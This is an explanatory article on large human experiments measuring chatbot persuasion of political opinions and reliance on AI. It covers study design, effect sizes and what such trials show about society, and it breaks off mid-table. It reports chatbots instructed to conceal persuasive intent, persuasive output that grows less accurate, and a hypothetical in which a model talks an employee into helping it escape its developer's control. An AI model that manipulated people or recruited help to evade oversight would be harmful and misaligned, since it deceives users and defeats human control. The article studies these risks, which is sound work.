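# Large human studies of AI persuasion and reliance, and what they measure about society

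## How large human studies of AI work and how to read their results

Large human studies of AI are experiments in which thousands of people talk with an AI system, usually a chatbot, and researchers measure how the conversations affect them. The researchers track outcomes such as opinions on tax or immigration, petition signatures, trust in advice and attachment to the chatbot. Universities run many of these experiments, but the largest come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the UK government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute to test advanced AI systems and study their effects on people.

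AISI researcher Gausen (2025) reports in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* that the institute's trials had covered nearly 100,000 participants by late 2025. She divides the capacity to influence people into three kinds. Deception means deliberately and strategically misinforming a user. Persuasion means directly convincing users to adopt a belief or take an action. Relationship-seeking means producing output that encourages users to treat the system as a social partner, for instance by mirroring their emotions. About 77,000 participants took part in persuasion experiments. Another 16,000 played games in which they had a reason to keep information from their conversation partner if it was an AI, and 3,500 joined a month-long trial of chatbots with varying degrees of relationship-seeking.

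The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this kind of work a "human impact study", and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the results in a chapter headed "Societal impacts". The heading matters because one of the larger worries about AI concerns whole societies. People might hand over one decision after another to AI systems, such as which news to read, whom to hire or how to answer a constituent's letter. Each step may be small and sensible, but over the years human influence over the economy, culture and government could still shrink a good deal. Some theorists call this process gradual disempowerment. A test of a single model would not reveal it, because the change would lie in how much people and institutions had come to rely on such models.

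The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* raises concerns close to this one in two places. Its Human Influence programme is based on the observation that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, which could then subtly steer them and erode their autonomy. The programme mainly uses "lab-based human user studies" of effects on individuals, and the trials above are part of it. A separate Societal Resilience programme, new in 2025, set out to track how businesses, organisations and individuals adopt AI. Its listed risks include "widespread human overreliance on AI systems".

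Do the trials measure effects on society or properties of models? And what can we conclude from them about slow, cumulative change in how much say people have over their institutions?

### One experiment, step by step

Most of the persuasion trials share a design. A good example is the 77,000-person study described in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited British adults through Prolific, a company that keeps a panel of paid study participants. Recruits passed a short writing test, read a consent form warning that they might talk with an AI model, and gave some facts about themselves. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one political issue. For the baseline, participants rated their agreement with three statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their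 own words.

The study then randomly assigned participants to a treatment or control group, which makes it an experiment. The treatment group chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of a fixed position. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The study also randomized which model each participant talked to, which rhetorical strategy it used and whether it had personal information about them. Conversations ran from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants needed to complete only two turns to be paid.

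Immediately afterwards, everyone answered the same agreement questions again, rated the conversation and received a debrief explaining the study's purpose. In one of the study's three experiments, the researchers asked the questions again a month later to see how much of any change had lasted.

For a later pair of experiments, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) paid participants about £12 an hour, ran an automatic check for bots and excluded anyone who failed an attention test. They told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, which makes the debrief important. The control group also talked with an AI, about recycling, fluoride, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. Without that conversation, the two groups would have differed both in whether they had heard the argument and in whether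 they had spent several minutes talking with an articulate AI.

### What random assignment buys

People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot differ from people who don't. They may be younger, more curious, or already somewhat inclined to change their minds, and any of these could explain a later difference in opinion. Assigning people to groups at random removes this problem because nothing about a person affects which group they land in. With enough people, the groups are similar on average in age, party, and even traits nobody measured. If their opinions then differ by more than chance would produce, the conversation caused the difference. Researchers express the remaining uncertainty from chance as a confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data. The range narrows as the sample grows, which is the main reason researchers recruit thousands of people.

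A field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, includes a check on this logic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. Two of the groups used the same unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, so their opinions at the end should have matched. They did, with an estimated gap of less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread.

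A study that asks for people's opinions before and after a conversation with an AI still needs a control group, because answers can shift a little when people see a question twice or guess what the researcher hopes for. Comparing against a control group removes some of that effect. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* therefore defines its measure as the difference between the groups' average opinions after the conversation. Adjusting for the baseline answers makes the estimate more precise, because it removes much of the variation that existed before the conversation.

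Random assignment makes groups comparable, but dropouts can bias the comparison. If people annoyed by a pushy chatbot quit before the final question, the chatbot will seem more persuasive than it is. In the 2025 study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and their main results held. In the first of the 2026 experiments, 8,412 people were randomly assigned, 339 left before the end and 73 failed the attention check, leaving 8,000 in the published analysis. These losses are small for online research.

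### Who is in a paid panel

Random assignment determines which treatment participants get, but not who takes part, and people on paid panels have chosen to answer questions online for money. Researchers often call a panel sample "representative". AISI, for example, describes one of its surveys, of 2,028 people, as "census-representative". The label normally means that the sample matches the population on a few recorded traits, such as age, sex and ethnicity, but the sample can still differ in other ways. *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025) notes about its own American sample that Prolific's members differ from the general public in what they know about security and privacy. They may well also differ in patience, interest in politics and ease with chatbots.

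How much an unrepresentative panel distorts a result depends on what the study estimates. An estimate of how many people use AI for some purpose will be off if the panel contains too many heavy users. A treatment effect estimate is more robust, because it misleads only if panel members respond to the conversation differently from other people. A panel that leans young, for example, doesn't bias the estimate if the conversation affects young and old people equally. Researchers can partly check this within the sample, but not for people who would never join a panel.

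A newer concern is that some answers may come from AI rather than people. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific members with 712,930 of their submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, and one member in twenty accounted for 64% of those. The true rate could be higher, because these records don't include help from other chatbots. The paper cites a simulation in which AI help with 10% of responses shrank an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. In another simulation, contamination inflated an effect, so the error can go in either direction. At a rate of 1%, however, neither result gives much reason to discard the large trials.

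Participant totals may count the same person more than once. The 2025 study's total is the sum of three samples, of 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812, which the researchers recruited from Prolific's British members in a little over five months. Sehgal and colleagues put the number of active British members at 53,504 in 2026. The comparison is rough because panels gain and lose members, but it suggests that many people took part more than once. The 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues gives both counts, 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. "Nearly 100,000" is probably best read as a count of participations.

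### One effect in several units

Researchers report the size of an effect in scale points, standard deviations or percentage points, and the same result can look tiny in one unit and impressive in another. In an invented example, 100 people in a control group rate their support for a policy from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two treatment groups of 100 people each rate the same policy after a conversation, with a different conversation for each group.

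| Answer | Control group | Conversation A: ten neutrals come to agree | Conversation B: ten firm opponents soften |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly disagree | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2, disagree | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 3, neutral | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 4, agree | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 5, strongly agree | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average answer | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Share who agree | 40% | 50% | 40% |

Both conversations have an effect of 0.1 scale points. The control group's answers have a standard deviation of about 1.14 points, so both effects equal 0.1 / 1.14, or 0.09 standard deviations. This unit lets researchers compare studies that use different scales, but the result also depends on how spread out opinions are. If the control group's opinions were half as spread out, the same 0.1 points would equal 0.18 standard deviations. Conversation A raises the share of people who agree by 10 percentage points, while conversation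 B leaves it unchanged because the people it moved were still opponents afterwards.

"Percentage points" can mean two different things in these studies. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 and called each step a percentage point. An effect of ten points could mean that everybody moved by ten, or that one person in ten moved from one end of the scale to the other. Both invented conversations would have an effect of 2.5 points on a scale of that kind. In the 2026 study of petitions, a percentage point is one more person in every hundred who signs. Converting one kind of point into the other requires knowing how the answers were distributed.

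Velez and colleagues report the same comparisons in all three units in their experiment on opinion about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. One openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers treated one of their questions as a yes-or-no vote, with neutral answers counted as no, the shift was 21 percentage points. For a chatbot that slipped in arguments unannounced over eight weeks, the figures were 0.034 standard deviations, 0.05 points and 1 percentage point. The confidence interval for the last figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so that measure alone cannot rule out zero effect. Counting votes leaves out any change of opinion that doesn't move someone between no and yes, so small effects can go undetected.

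### Assignment and exposure

In a paid survey, almost everyone assigned to a persuasive conversation has one. When people use a chatbot as they please, many never bring up the subject the researchers want to persuade them about, so the group average includes people who never heard the argument.

In another invented trial, researchers assign 100 people to a chatbot instructed to argue for a policy whenever the conversation turns to money, and 100 to an ordinary chatbot. Only half of the first group talk about money. Afterward, the first group's average opinion is 0.1 points higher than the second's. This difference is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being assigned to a condition whether or not people saw its content. If assignment didn't change the opinions of the 50 who never saw the argument, the other 50 must have shifted by 0.2 points on average. That is the complier effect,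 the effect on people who saw the content because of their assignment. In general, the complier effect is the intention-to-treat effect divided by the difference in exposure rates between the two groups.

The division assumes that assignment changes opinions only through the content in question, and that it doesn't keep anyone from seeing content they would otherwise have seen. A chatbot whose instructions also made it more irritating would violate the first assumption. Researchers can't simply compare the fifty who heard the argument with the whole control group, because those fifty are the people who talk about money, and the comparison would bring back the self-selection that random assignment removed.

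In the eight-week experiment, 60% of the people assigned to the slanted chatbot had at least one conversation that mentioned a basic income. The effect of 0.034 standard deviations is an intention-to-treat estimate, averaged over everyone assigned to that chatbot, whether or not the policy came up. If nobody in the comparison groups had met similar arguments, dividing by 0.6 would give an effect of roughly 0.06 on those who were exposed, still only about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Part of the gap is presumably due to lower exposure, since the chatbot was instructed to bring up the policy only in passing. The 0.034 is the more relevant figure for a company that wants to know what it would gain by slanting its product this way, because its customers would also mostly be talking about other things.

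## What separates a test of a model from a measurement of society

The 77,000-person study by Hackenburg and colleagues shows both which language models persuade more and how a persuasive conversation changes opinions. Neither finding shows how British opinion has changed since chatbots became common.

A model test measures a model under set conditions. It might find, for example, that model A persuades people more than model B with these instructions. People may take part, but researchers use their responses to measure the model, much as a company uses tasters to compare two recipes.

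What AISI calls a human impact study estimates how an AI system affects the people who use it. Each result is an estimate for a particular group of people, form of contact with AI and outcome.

A societal measurement estimates how people's actual use of AI has changed a population or institution. This requires estimating what the population or institution would have been like without that use. A count of how many voters ask chatbots about an election describes society, but it doesn't show what the chatbots changed.

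Most persuasion trials are both model tests and human impact studies, and organisations categorise them differently, so a trial's category is a poor guide to what it estimates. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India. Google had already published some of the results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the document that describes the model. AISI puts similar trials under "societal impacts". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists "influence and manipulation" as a risk from malicious use and "risks to human autonomy" as a systemic risk.

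### Three layers of evaluation

The best-known attempt to sort such studies is Google DeepMind's *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023). It draws on the idea from safety engineering that checking each component of a complex system separately can miss failures that arise when the components and their users interact. The paper proposes evaluating AI at three layers, which differ in what the evaluator examines.

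They used misinformation as an example. A capability evaluation can show that a model tends to produce false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who uses the system and how the product presents its output, so evaluators also need to study how people interact with the system. Damage to public knowledge depends on further conditions, such as whether a country has trusted fact-checking institutions, and an evaluation of systemic impact studies those conditions.

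The persuasion trials belong to the human interaction layer, where Weidinger and colleagues also put experiments on overreliance. They warned that work at this layer gives "limited insights" into what a system may do when deployed at scale. They described the boundaries between layers as gradual and didn't require evaluators to finish one layer before starting another. Most of the safety evaluations they found up to October 2023 tested capabilities, and few examined human interaction or systemic impact.

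Other researchers have since adopted the scheme. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among the people who label training data, restates the three layers as a framework for judging safety. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) gives a reason to keep the middle layer separate. A tester can identify illegal content by reading it, but some harms are effects of the conversation on the user, and finding them requires evidence that the model's behaviour changed the person's beliefs, decisions or dependence. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluation metrics must apply to real-world performance, and looks to aerospace and drug development for examples of how to do this.

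Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) draw the distinction differently in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. They found the 2023 taxonomy of harms too narrowly focused on model behaviour, and preferred a two-level scheme that separates properties of the model itself from effects on people and society that depend on deployment. Their review of 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources left out the second level. The "social impacts" in their title are matters such as bias, privacy and energy use, which testers can often assess before anyone deploys the model. A persuasion trial is hard to place in this scheme because it measures an effect on people without any deployment.

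*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts effects by their distance from the model's output. First-order effects are the immediate outputs, second-order effects are longer-term results of deployment, and third-order effects are broader changes from AI's role in society. A shift of opinion measured nine minutes after a conversation began fits none of these categories well, but the scheme is more useful for showing which effects such a measurement misses. A follow-up, *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026), describes broad societal shifts as "largely invisible" to current evaluation and points out that over-reliance on chatbots builds up over many interactions rather than from any single output.

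Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, urge researchers to treat a model as an intervention, like a drug in a medical trial, and to measure its effects on people. They contrast controlled trials, which they describe as causal and concerned with individuals, with field studies, which they describe as observational and concerned with populations. Much existing research fits this division, but whether a study can establish cause is a separate matter from whether it concerns a population. Velez and colleagues ran a causal study in the field by randomly assigning chatbots to people, who then used them for eight weeks.

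### Four questions that place a study

Labels such as "lab", "field" and "societal" are therefore less useful than four questions about a study's design.

The first difference is whether the researchers varied the model or people's access to it. Giving one group a cautious chatbot and another a pushy one shows the effect of the difference in design, assuming people will use a chatbot either way. Giving one group a chatbot and the other none shows the effect of having one. A trial comparing chatbots might find no effect even if every chatbot on the market made people a little less likely to phone a friend.

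It also matters whether the researchers or the user chose the encounter. If the researchers chose it, the trial can show what effect a conversation would have if it took place, but not how often such conversations take place outside the trial.

A study can record outcomes for individuals, such as opinions, signatures and hours of use, or for institutions, such as a council's decision or the number of officials who check benefit claims by hand. Researchers can't determine an institution's outcome by averaging individuals' answers. For example, a two-point rise in support for a tax might or might not change a government's plans, depending on what the government was already inclined to do and who lobbied it.

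What a study measures also depends on its comparison group. In one experiment, the UK AI Security Institute compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot to people who searched the internet themselves, and found almost identical effects on political knowledge. The search group represented what people would probably do without a chatbot. A comparison with people who read nothing would have tested whether chatbots inform people at all.

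People in the control groups of these trials still live in a society that uses AI. They may read news that AI helped to write, work for employers who use AI, and talk to friends who have taken a chatbot's advice. Any effect that is equal in both groups cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's.

Whatever its sample size, a study comes closer to measuring society when it varies access to AI, lets people choose their own encounters with it, records what happens to a population or institution, and includes a comparison that represents life with less AI.

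### The same experiment on 77 million people

Suppose researchers repeated the survey experiment with 77 million people, a thousand times as many as before and more than the population of the UK. For simplicity, assume there are two equal groups and opinions on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25. The margin of error on the difference between the groups' averages is then 1.96 × 25 × √(2/n), where n is the number of people in each group.

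With 38,500 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.35 points, so an estimated effect of 10 points would have a confidence interval of 9.65–10.35. With 38.5 million in each group, the margin would be about 0.011 points and the interval roughly 9.99–10.01. Recruiting everyone in the country would also remove any doubt about whether a paid panel resembles the rest of the population.

The researchers would still be estimating the average difference in opinion, straight after the conversation, between people assigned to be persuaded and people who weren't. They would know that difference to a hundredth of a point, but not how many people would have started such a conversation unprompted, which side the chatbot would have taken, or what Parliament would have done about any change in opinion.

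The calculation also assumes that participants don't influence one another. That is reasonable when they are strangers scattered across a large country, but it would fail if half the country were in the treatment group. People would repeat the arguments to relatives in the control group, and newspapers would cover the experiment. Opinion in the control group would then shift too, so the measured difference could shrink even while national opinion shifted further.

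To capture that wider shift, researchers would have to compare whole communities, for example by giving the chatbot to some towns and not to others. Precision would depend mainly on the number of towns, because people in the same town hear the same arguments and local news. A study of one country as a whole has a sample size of one, however many people live there.

### Three hard cases

Three invented studies show how the questions work when a design has some features of a societal measurement but lacks others.

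| Study | What varies | Who chooses the encounter | Whose outcome | What the comparison group stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 adults, matched to the census, discuss immigration with a chatbot for ten minutes | Whether the chatbot argues for a position | Researchers | A person's opinion | A conversation without persuasion |
| 300 office workers, half of whom get a chatbot for three months and use it as they like | Access | The workers | How often a person asks a colleague for advice | Working without that chatbot |
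| A company gives half of its ten million users a chatbot that ends conversations sooner | The product's design | The users | A person's hours of use | The product as it was |

The census-matched study is a human impact study with a good sample. Its participants were representative of the population, but spending ten minutes discussing immigration with a chatbot may resemble very little of what people usually do with one. Estimating how AI has affected a population would require a representative sample of both people and the situations in which they use AI.

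The office study is also a human impact study, and its estimate would have a wide margin of error. But that estimate concerns access to a tool that people use for their own purposes, which is closer to a societal measurement than anything the 77-million-person experiment could deliver. The office study could become a societal measurement if the researchers randomly assigned whole offices and recorded how many decisions each office still made without the chatbot. Weidinger and colleagues allow for studies on this scale, since their systemic layer includes local systems such as a clinic. The result would cover only those offices, and applying it to the rest of the economy would need further evidence.

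The product change is a human impact study of one design decision, although its millions of real users in ordinary conversations make it look the most like a measurement of society. It would show whether the new version reduces hours of use, but the effects that both versions share would cancel out, including any effect of having a chatbot at all. If the company changed the product for everyone on the same day, there would be no control group, and analysts would have to compare use before and after. An election or a school holiday might then explain the difference. Outsiders often couldn't check the results, because companies hold most of the data on everyday use, as Mitchell and colleagues note.

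### How AISI describes its own work

AISI has grouped effects on individuals with effects on society since its early days. In 2024, the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described how it tests models and defined its societal impacts work as evaluating the "direct impact" of advanced AI on both. The definition covered how interacting with AI affects people and what tasks they use it for.

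The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a narrower account, in which the UK AI Security Institute says it can identify societal impacts "closely coupled with capability progress", as opposed to "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". The chapter's main persuasion graph plots the average shift in people's opinions against the computation used to train each model. This is a model test because the graph shows a trend across models. The institute also cautions that its evaluations don't capture every factor that will shape real-world impact.

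Two job advertisements from 2026 show how UK AISI divides the work. In *Research Assistant*, the Human Influence team describes measuring the impacts of AI "on human users". In *Research Engineer*, a separate Societal Impacts team describes studying risks from deployment. Its typical projects include experiments on people, evaluations of models, and datasets that track how many people a risk reaches and how severe it is, so the team's name covers all three kinds of evidence.

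There is a good case for the label. AI can't change an election by persuading voters unless it can persuade individuals, and a trial can test whether it can. A null result under conditions that favour persuasion would make the larger worry much less plausible. Gausen adds that influence over people is also part of other risks, for instance if a model talked an employee into helping it escape its developer's control. Governments also want warning before a system is in wide use, when there is no societal effect to measure yet. Once there is one, elections, recessions and other technologies will make its cause hard to isolate, whereas a randomized trial can isolate the cause of a change in individuals.

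This argument works best for effects that depend on how a user thinks. AI can also change an institution without persuading anybody, as when an agency automates its claims office and the people affected never speak to a chatbot. Even when persuasion is the mechanism, a survey experiment measures only the first step, which is how people respond to a conversation they were assigned. Calling the result a societal impact assumes that such conversations happen often, that their effects don't cancel out, and that institutions respond. "Societal impacts" is a fair name for a research programme that aims to study all of these, but it is too broad for the result of one such experiment.

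The phrase "closely coupled with capability progress" raises a more serious difficulty. Gradual disempowerment could depend more on adoption than on capability. Officials could hand over more decisions every year to a model that never improved, because colleagues were doing the same or because the staff who used to make them had left. A search for impacts that rise with capability could easily miss this. AISI's Societal Resilience team, whose task is to track adoption, is better placed to notice it, and also plans to study how individual harms might cascade. But the team has little evidence to start from. In UK AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, it writes that "we lack reliable data" on how different sectors use advanced AI and to what effect.

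## How far a persuasive conversation moves opinions

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average persuasive conversation moved people 9.4 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's position. The study covered 707 positions, for example that Britain should reach zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Most of the control group also chatted with an AI, about subjects such as cats, e-books and working from home. Based on Prolific's account numbers, the 76,977 participations came from 42,357 people, although *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025) gives 76,977 as the number of adults.

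Much of this effect doesn't require a conversation. In two of the experiments, some participants instead read a 200-word message written by an AI model. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9, while conversations with the same models moved it 2.9 and 3.6 points further. The short message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation lasting several minutes. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interaction in the United States, but that study was smaller and could have missed a difference of three points.

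### Candidates and campaign advertisements

Views of well-known politicians seem harder to shift. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues in *Nature*, tested chatbots that each argued for a leading candidate in one of three national elections. In the US trial, two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). That trial had about 2,300 participants. The 2025 trials in Canada and Poland had about 1,500 and 2,100 participants, according to Scientific American, and found larger effects. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* puts the shift among opposition supporters at up to ten points. About one person in ten in those two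 trials reported a change in voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the US.

Americans had probably heard most of the arguments about Harris and Trump already. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less well. The participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics. People may not vote the way they say they will, and Hackenburg and colleagues ran separate experiments in 2026 to test whether persuasion leads people to sign petitions or donate money.

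AIhub describes the Harris result as roughly four times the effect of political advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that such comparisons take the figure for advertisements from earlier experiments, with different participants and settings. In August 2025 they tested advertisements and chatbots in the same survey of 12,988 people. One question was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with one of four chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the video blank, so they estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a figure from a previous survey. The effect of the chatbots was 13.6 points.

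The 20.3 figure counts people, so it isn't comparable with the British study's 9.4 points on a scale. The comparison with advertisements leaves out effort. The median conversation ran seven turns, with more than 600 words from the chatbot, while a campaign can show a 30-second video to people who would never start such a conversation.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the contributions of a model's size, its training, its instructions and its information about the user. Their main estimates, in points on the 100-point scale, were:

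| Change | Added effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message, GPT-4o | 2.94 | 1.45 to 4.43 |
| Conversation instead of a written message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 2.55 to 4.65 |
| Ten times as much computation in pre-training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
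| Reward modelling, open models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Reward modelling, commercial models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

Except for the comparisons with a written message, these estimates are tests of models, so it matters less that the participants came from a paid panel. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which effects in online panels correlated strongly with effects in nationally representative samples. Even if every effect were smaller among the general public, the large ones would probably still be larger than the small ones.

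The researchers use "size" to mean the computation used in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. To isolate its effect, they gave the same further training in conversation to open models of many sizes, which anyone can download and modify. In the first experiment, the smallest model moved opinion by 1.2 points, not clearly different from zero, and the largest by 8.7. Within this group, a tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 points, with an interval of 1.42 to 2.25.

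Commercial models showed no such clear pattern. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3. Yet outside estimates suggest those two took roughly five and twelve times as much computation, respectively. The March version also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by more than the researchers' trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. They attribute this gap to post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. That is plausible, but outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed, and it is only an estimate that the two versions are the same size.

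The researchers also tried two ways of training models to persuade. One was supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on chosen examples so that its output comes to resemble them. They used about 9,000 conversations from the first experiment, after which people had changed their minds more than their starting opinions and backgrounds would predict. This produced no clear gain in persuasiveness. An unusually large change of mind may be due more to the person, or to chance, than to the chatbot's technique. If that was true of these conversations, the model would have had little to learn from them.

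Reward modelling uses a second model to choose among a chatbot's draft replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. In the later experiments, whenever a participant wrote something, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. The method increased the persuasiveness of open models much more than that of commercial ones, possibly because a commercial model's drafts resembled one another, which left less to choose from.

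Hackenburg and colleagues report in their preprint that a small Llama model from Meta moved opinions by about 6 points without a reward model and 9 points with one, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems, and in the press release Hackenburg speaks of fine-tuning very small models to match massive ones. The result supports this less well than it first appears to, because the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o and had learned from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Somebody with a small model and a laptop would have neither GPT-4o to train as a reward model nor the conversations to train it on.

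Instructions mattered about as much as the reward model did. Each chatbot received one of eight prompts, and the one that asked for facts and evidence worked best. Political scientists have studied human campaigners who use moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before making any argument. Prompts for these techniques did worse than one that simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

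Of the factors that had a clear effect, giving the chatbot personal information about the participant had the smallest. Some chatbots received the participant's initial rating and reasons, and in later experiments they also received details such as age, education and party. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain as support for theories in which the same message affects different people in similar ways. If they are right, the result tells us about people as well as models. But users could reveal personal information to any of the chatbots through what they wrote, so the comparison measures only the effect of providing more.

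Chen and colleagues found differences among newer models too. In November 2025 they tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and xAI's Grok 4 on 6,157 people, with each chatbot arguing against the participant's own view. On the minimum wage, Claude moved a net 16.7% of people across the line between agreeing and not agreeing, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5, 13.6% for Gemini and 10.7% for Grok. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so only the gap between Claude and Grok is clearly larger than chance would produce. An earlier Claude model also came first in August.

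Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. They base this on these models beating campaign advertisements, whereas an earlier study with Claude 3.5 found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Their own two experiments can't confirm the trend, because the chatbots in the August experiment also talked to people who already agreed with them.

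### Facts, true and false

When prompted to give evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested. The election trials fit this account, since Nature Asia (2025) reports that arguments about policy persuaded more than arguments about a candidate's personality.

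However, the researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also change a chatbot's tone or the length of its replies, so something other than the facts may have persuaded people. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 (almost no relationship) to 0.99 (a nearly perfect one).

Chen and colleagues give a stronger reason for doubt, because they used exactly the same information prompt and found no overall advantage. The prompt cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. They report that it helped Claude and Grok, but those gains were small compared with their margins of error. In the British study, the same prompt had worked best on earlier OpenAI models, so its effect can apparently reverse from one generation to the next. Findings about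 which instructions make a chatbot persuasive may therefore not hold for long.

GPT-5.2 also rated 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Explicit sources and numbers had almost no association with changes of opinion. Suggestions of concrete action, such as phoning a state representative, had the strongest association. This is weak evidence about what works, because a chatbot may suggest a phone call when the person already seems convinced.

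Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the British study and a version with web search to rate each one's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings correlated with the AI's at 0.84. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50.

Accuracy usually fell where persuasiveness rose. Under the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. Reward modelling lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 points, but supervised fine-tuning raised it by 4.9 points without making the models less persuasive.

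The researchers then estimated how far somebody could move opinion by combining the most effective model, training and prompt. An algorithm selected the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average and contained an average of 22.5 claims, about seven of them (30%) inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, about one of them (16%) inaccurate.

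These results don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a chatbot that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material. In the second experiment, a Llama model prompted to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information prompt. But this was a weak test, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

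Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, warn that the chatbots in the election trials also gave less reliable facts when they supported right-wing positions. This happened in all three countries, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Vargiu and Nai suspect the cause is an imbalance in the models' knowledge. If they are right, a campaign could spread more falsehoods than its rival while using the same model and the same instructions.

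### What remains after a month

Durability depends on what people do with an argument once the chatbot has gone: whether they remember it, hear the other side or lose interest. A follow-up therefore reveals something about people that a ranking of models can't. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their first experiment again after a month. For those who had read a message or talked with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the effects were:

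| Treatment | Right after | One month later | 95% interval at one month | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, ten issues | 8.8 | 3.2 | 2.1 to 4.2 | 36% |
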